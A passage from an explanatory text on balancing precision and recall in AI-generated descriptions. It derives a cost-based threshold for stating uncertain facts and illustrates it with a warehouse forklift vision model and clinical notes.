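Kalai and colleagues propose the penalty in the last row. If a model is instructed to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a wrong answer should lose 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At exactly 75% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

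### When precision should come first

The right balance between precision and recall depends on what the reader does with the output. Precision should have priority when the reader acts on each statement and can easily find anything left out. For example, a researcher who uses a short summary to decide whether to open a paper loses little if the summary omits a secondary result, but a false main result could make the whole reading list worse.

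Some statements also need strong evidence in any setting. A false accusation in a biography could damage someone's reputation, while leaving out a rumour usually does no harm.

Recall should take priority when the reader can't check the source and an omission will lead to a dangerous action, such as when a forklift keeps driving unless a description mentions a person.

The best trade-off between recall and precision can differ between facts in the same application. A clinical note needs high recall for allergies and high precision for doses, so one trade-off for the entire note will be wrong for some of its contents.

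### A threshold for uncertain facts

Expected penalties give a rule for whether a model should state a claim. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the claim being true. A correct decision carries no penalty, stating a false claim carries a penalty c_false, and leaving out a true one carries a penalty c_omit.

- expected cost of stating the fact = (1 − p) × c_false
- expected cost of leaving it out = p × c_omit

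Stating the fact is better when the first cost is lower than the second:

1. (1 − p) × c_false < p × c_omit
2. c_false < p × c_false + p × c_omit
3. p > c_false ÷ (c_false + c_omit)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of an omission, relative to a false statement | State the fact if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/20 as costly | 20/21 = 95% |
| Equally costly | 1/2 = 50% |
| 20 times as costly | 1/21 = 4.8% |
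| 100 times as costly | 1/101 = 1.0% |

Suppose that in the warehouse a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and missing a person does 20. A dark shape behind the pallet has a 10% chance of being a person. Mentioning a person has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and leaving it out has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The model should mention a person, even though the statement will be false nine times out of ten.

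CHAIR would count those nine statements as hallucinations, and a model trained to lower its CHAIR score would learn to leave the person out. That is the wrong decision if one collision is as bad as 20 needless stops. The figure of 20 is invented, and a real collision could easily be far worse than that.

The rule also works only if the model's probabilities are reliable. If a model gives certain shapes a 10% chance of being people but only 1% of them are, mentioning a person has an expected loss of 0.99, compared with 0.2 for omitting them. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of ten models on 750 questions about how new information changes the plausibility of a medical hypothesis. The models were systematically overconfident and chose the largest changes too often. Before using the threshold, a developer would have to compare the model's probabilities with how often it is right.

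When the evidence gives a 10% chance that a person is behind the pallet, a model can accurately say "there may be a person behind the pallet" instead of asserting that there is one or saying nothing. A false alarm is then less disruptive, because the driver can slow down and look instead of stopping. The cautious wording helps an automatic controller only if the program that reads the description keeps the word "may".

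### The cost of reporting too much

The basic rule assumes that a true statement is free, but every statement takes time to read and can distract from others. If reading a statement costs r, the threshold rises:

- p > (c_false + r) ÷ (c_false + c_omit)

With c_false = 1, c_omit = 20 and r = 0.5, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 7.1%. The effect is much larger for a trivial fact. If the penalty for leaving out the ceiling lights is 0.1, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 = 136%. No probability can exceed that, so the model should leave the lights out even when it is certain of them. This is the sound part of the argument that captions are selective, since a true fact belongs in the text only if omitting it would be worse than making the reader read it.

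Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. In an invented example, a model sees 1,000 dark shapes, each with a 5% chance of being a person. On average, reporting every shape causes 950 needless stops, while reporting none misses 50 people. If each miss counts as 20 needless stops, those misses are equivalent to 1,000 stops. The rule therefore favours reporting, but only by the equivalent of 50 stops.

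That gain disappears if the driver starts to ignore the warnings. Suppose the model also reports 100 clearer shapes, 90 of which are people. If the many weak warnings lead the driver to ignore half of all warnings, the driver misses 45 of those people, for a penalty of 900. The calculation for a single warning omits this effect because it treats warnings as independent.

Setting a vision-language model to favor recall over precision may add little coverage. When Mañas and colleagues switched from a setting that gave some weight to precision to one based only on recall, the Cover score on the AMBER benchmark barely rose, while the hallucination score more than doubled.

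In clinical notes, the equivalent problem is bloat, which Biro and colleagues found in one of the two scribes they audited. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a study in which ChatGPT's notes were longer and more detailed than notes that people typed or dictated. The ChatGPT notes scored 35.9 on a standard quality scale, against 30.4 for typed notes and 31.6 for dictated ones, but 4 of the 11 contained fictitious elements. The study is too small to show that length caused the inventions, but it does show that notes can be rated highly and still contain them.

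A developer can limit these problems by using a low threshold only for a short list of safety-critical facts. In the warehouse, the list might contain people and moving vehicles in the forklift's path, while boxes and wall clocks keep a threshold of 50% or more. An evaluator would then need to measure both recall and the false-alarm rate for the facts on the list.
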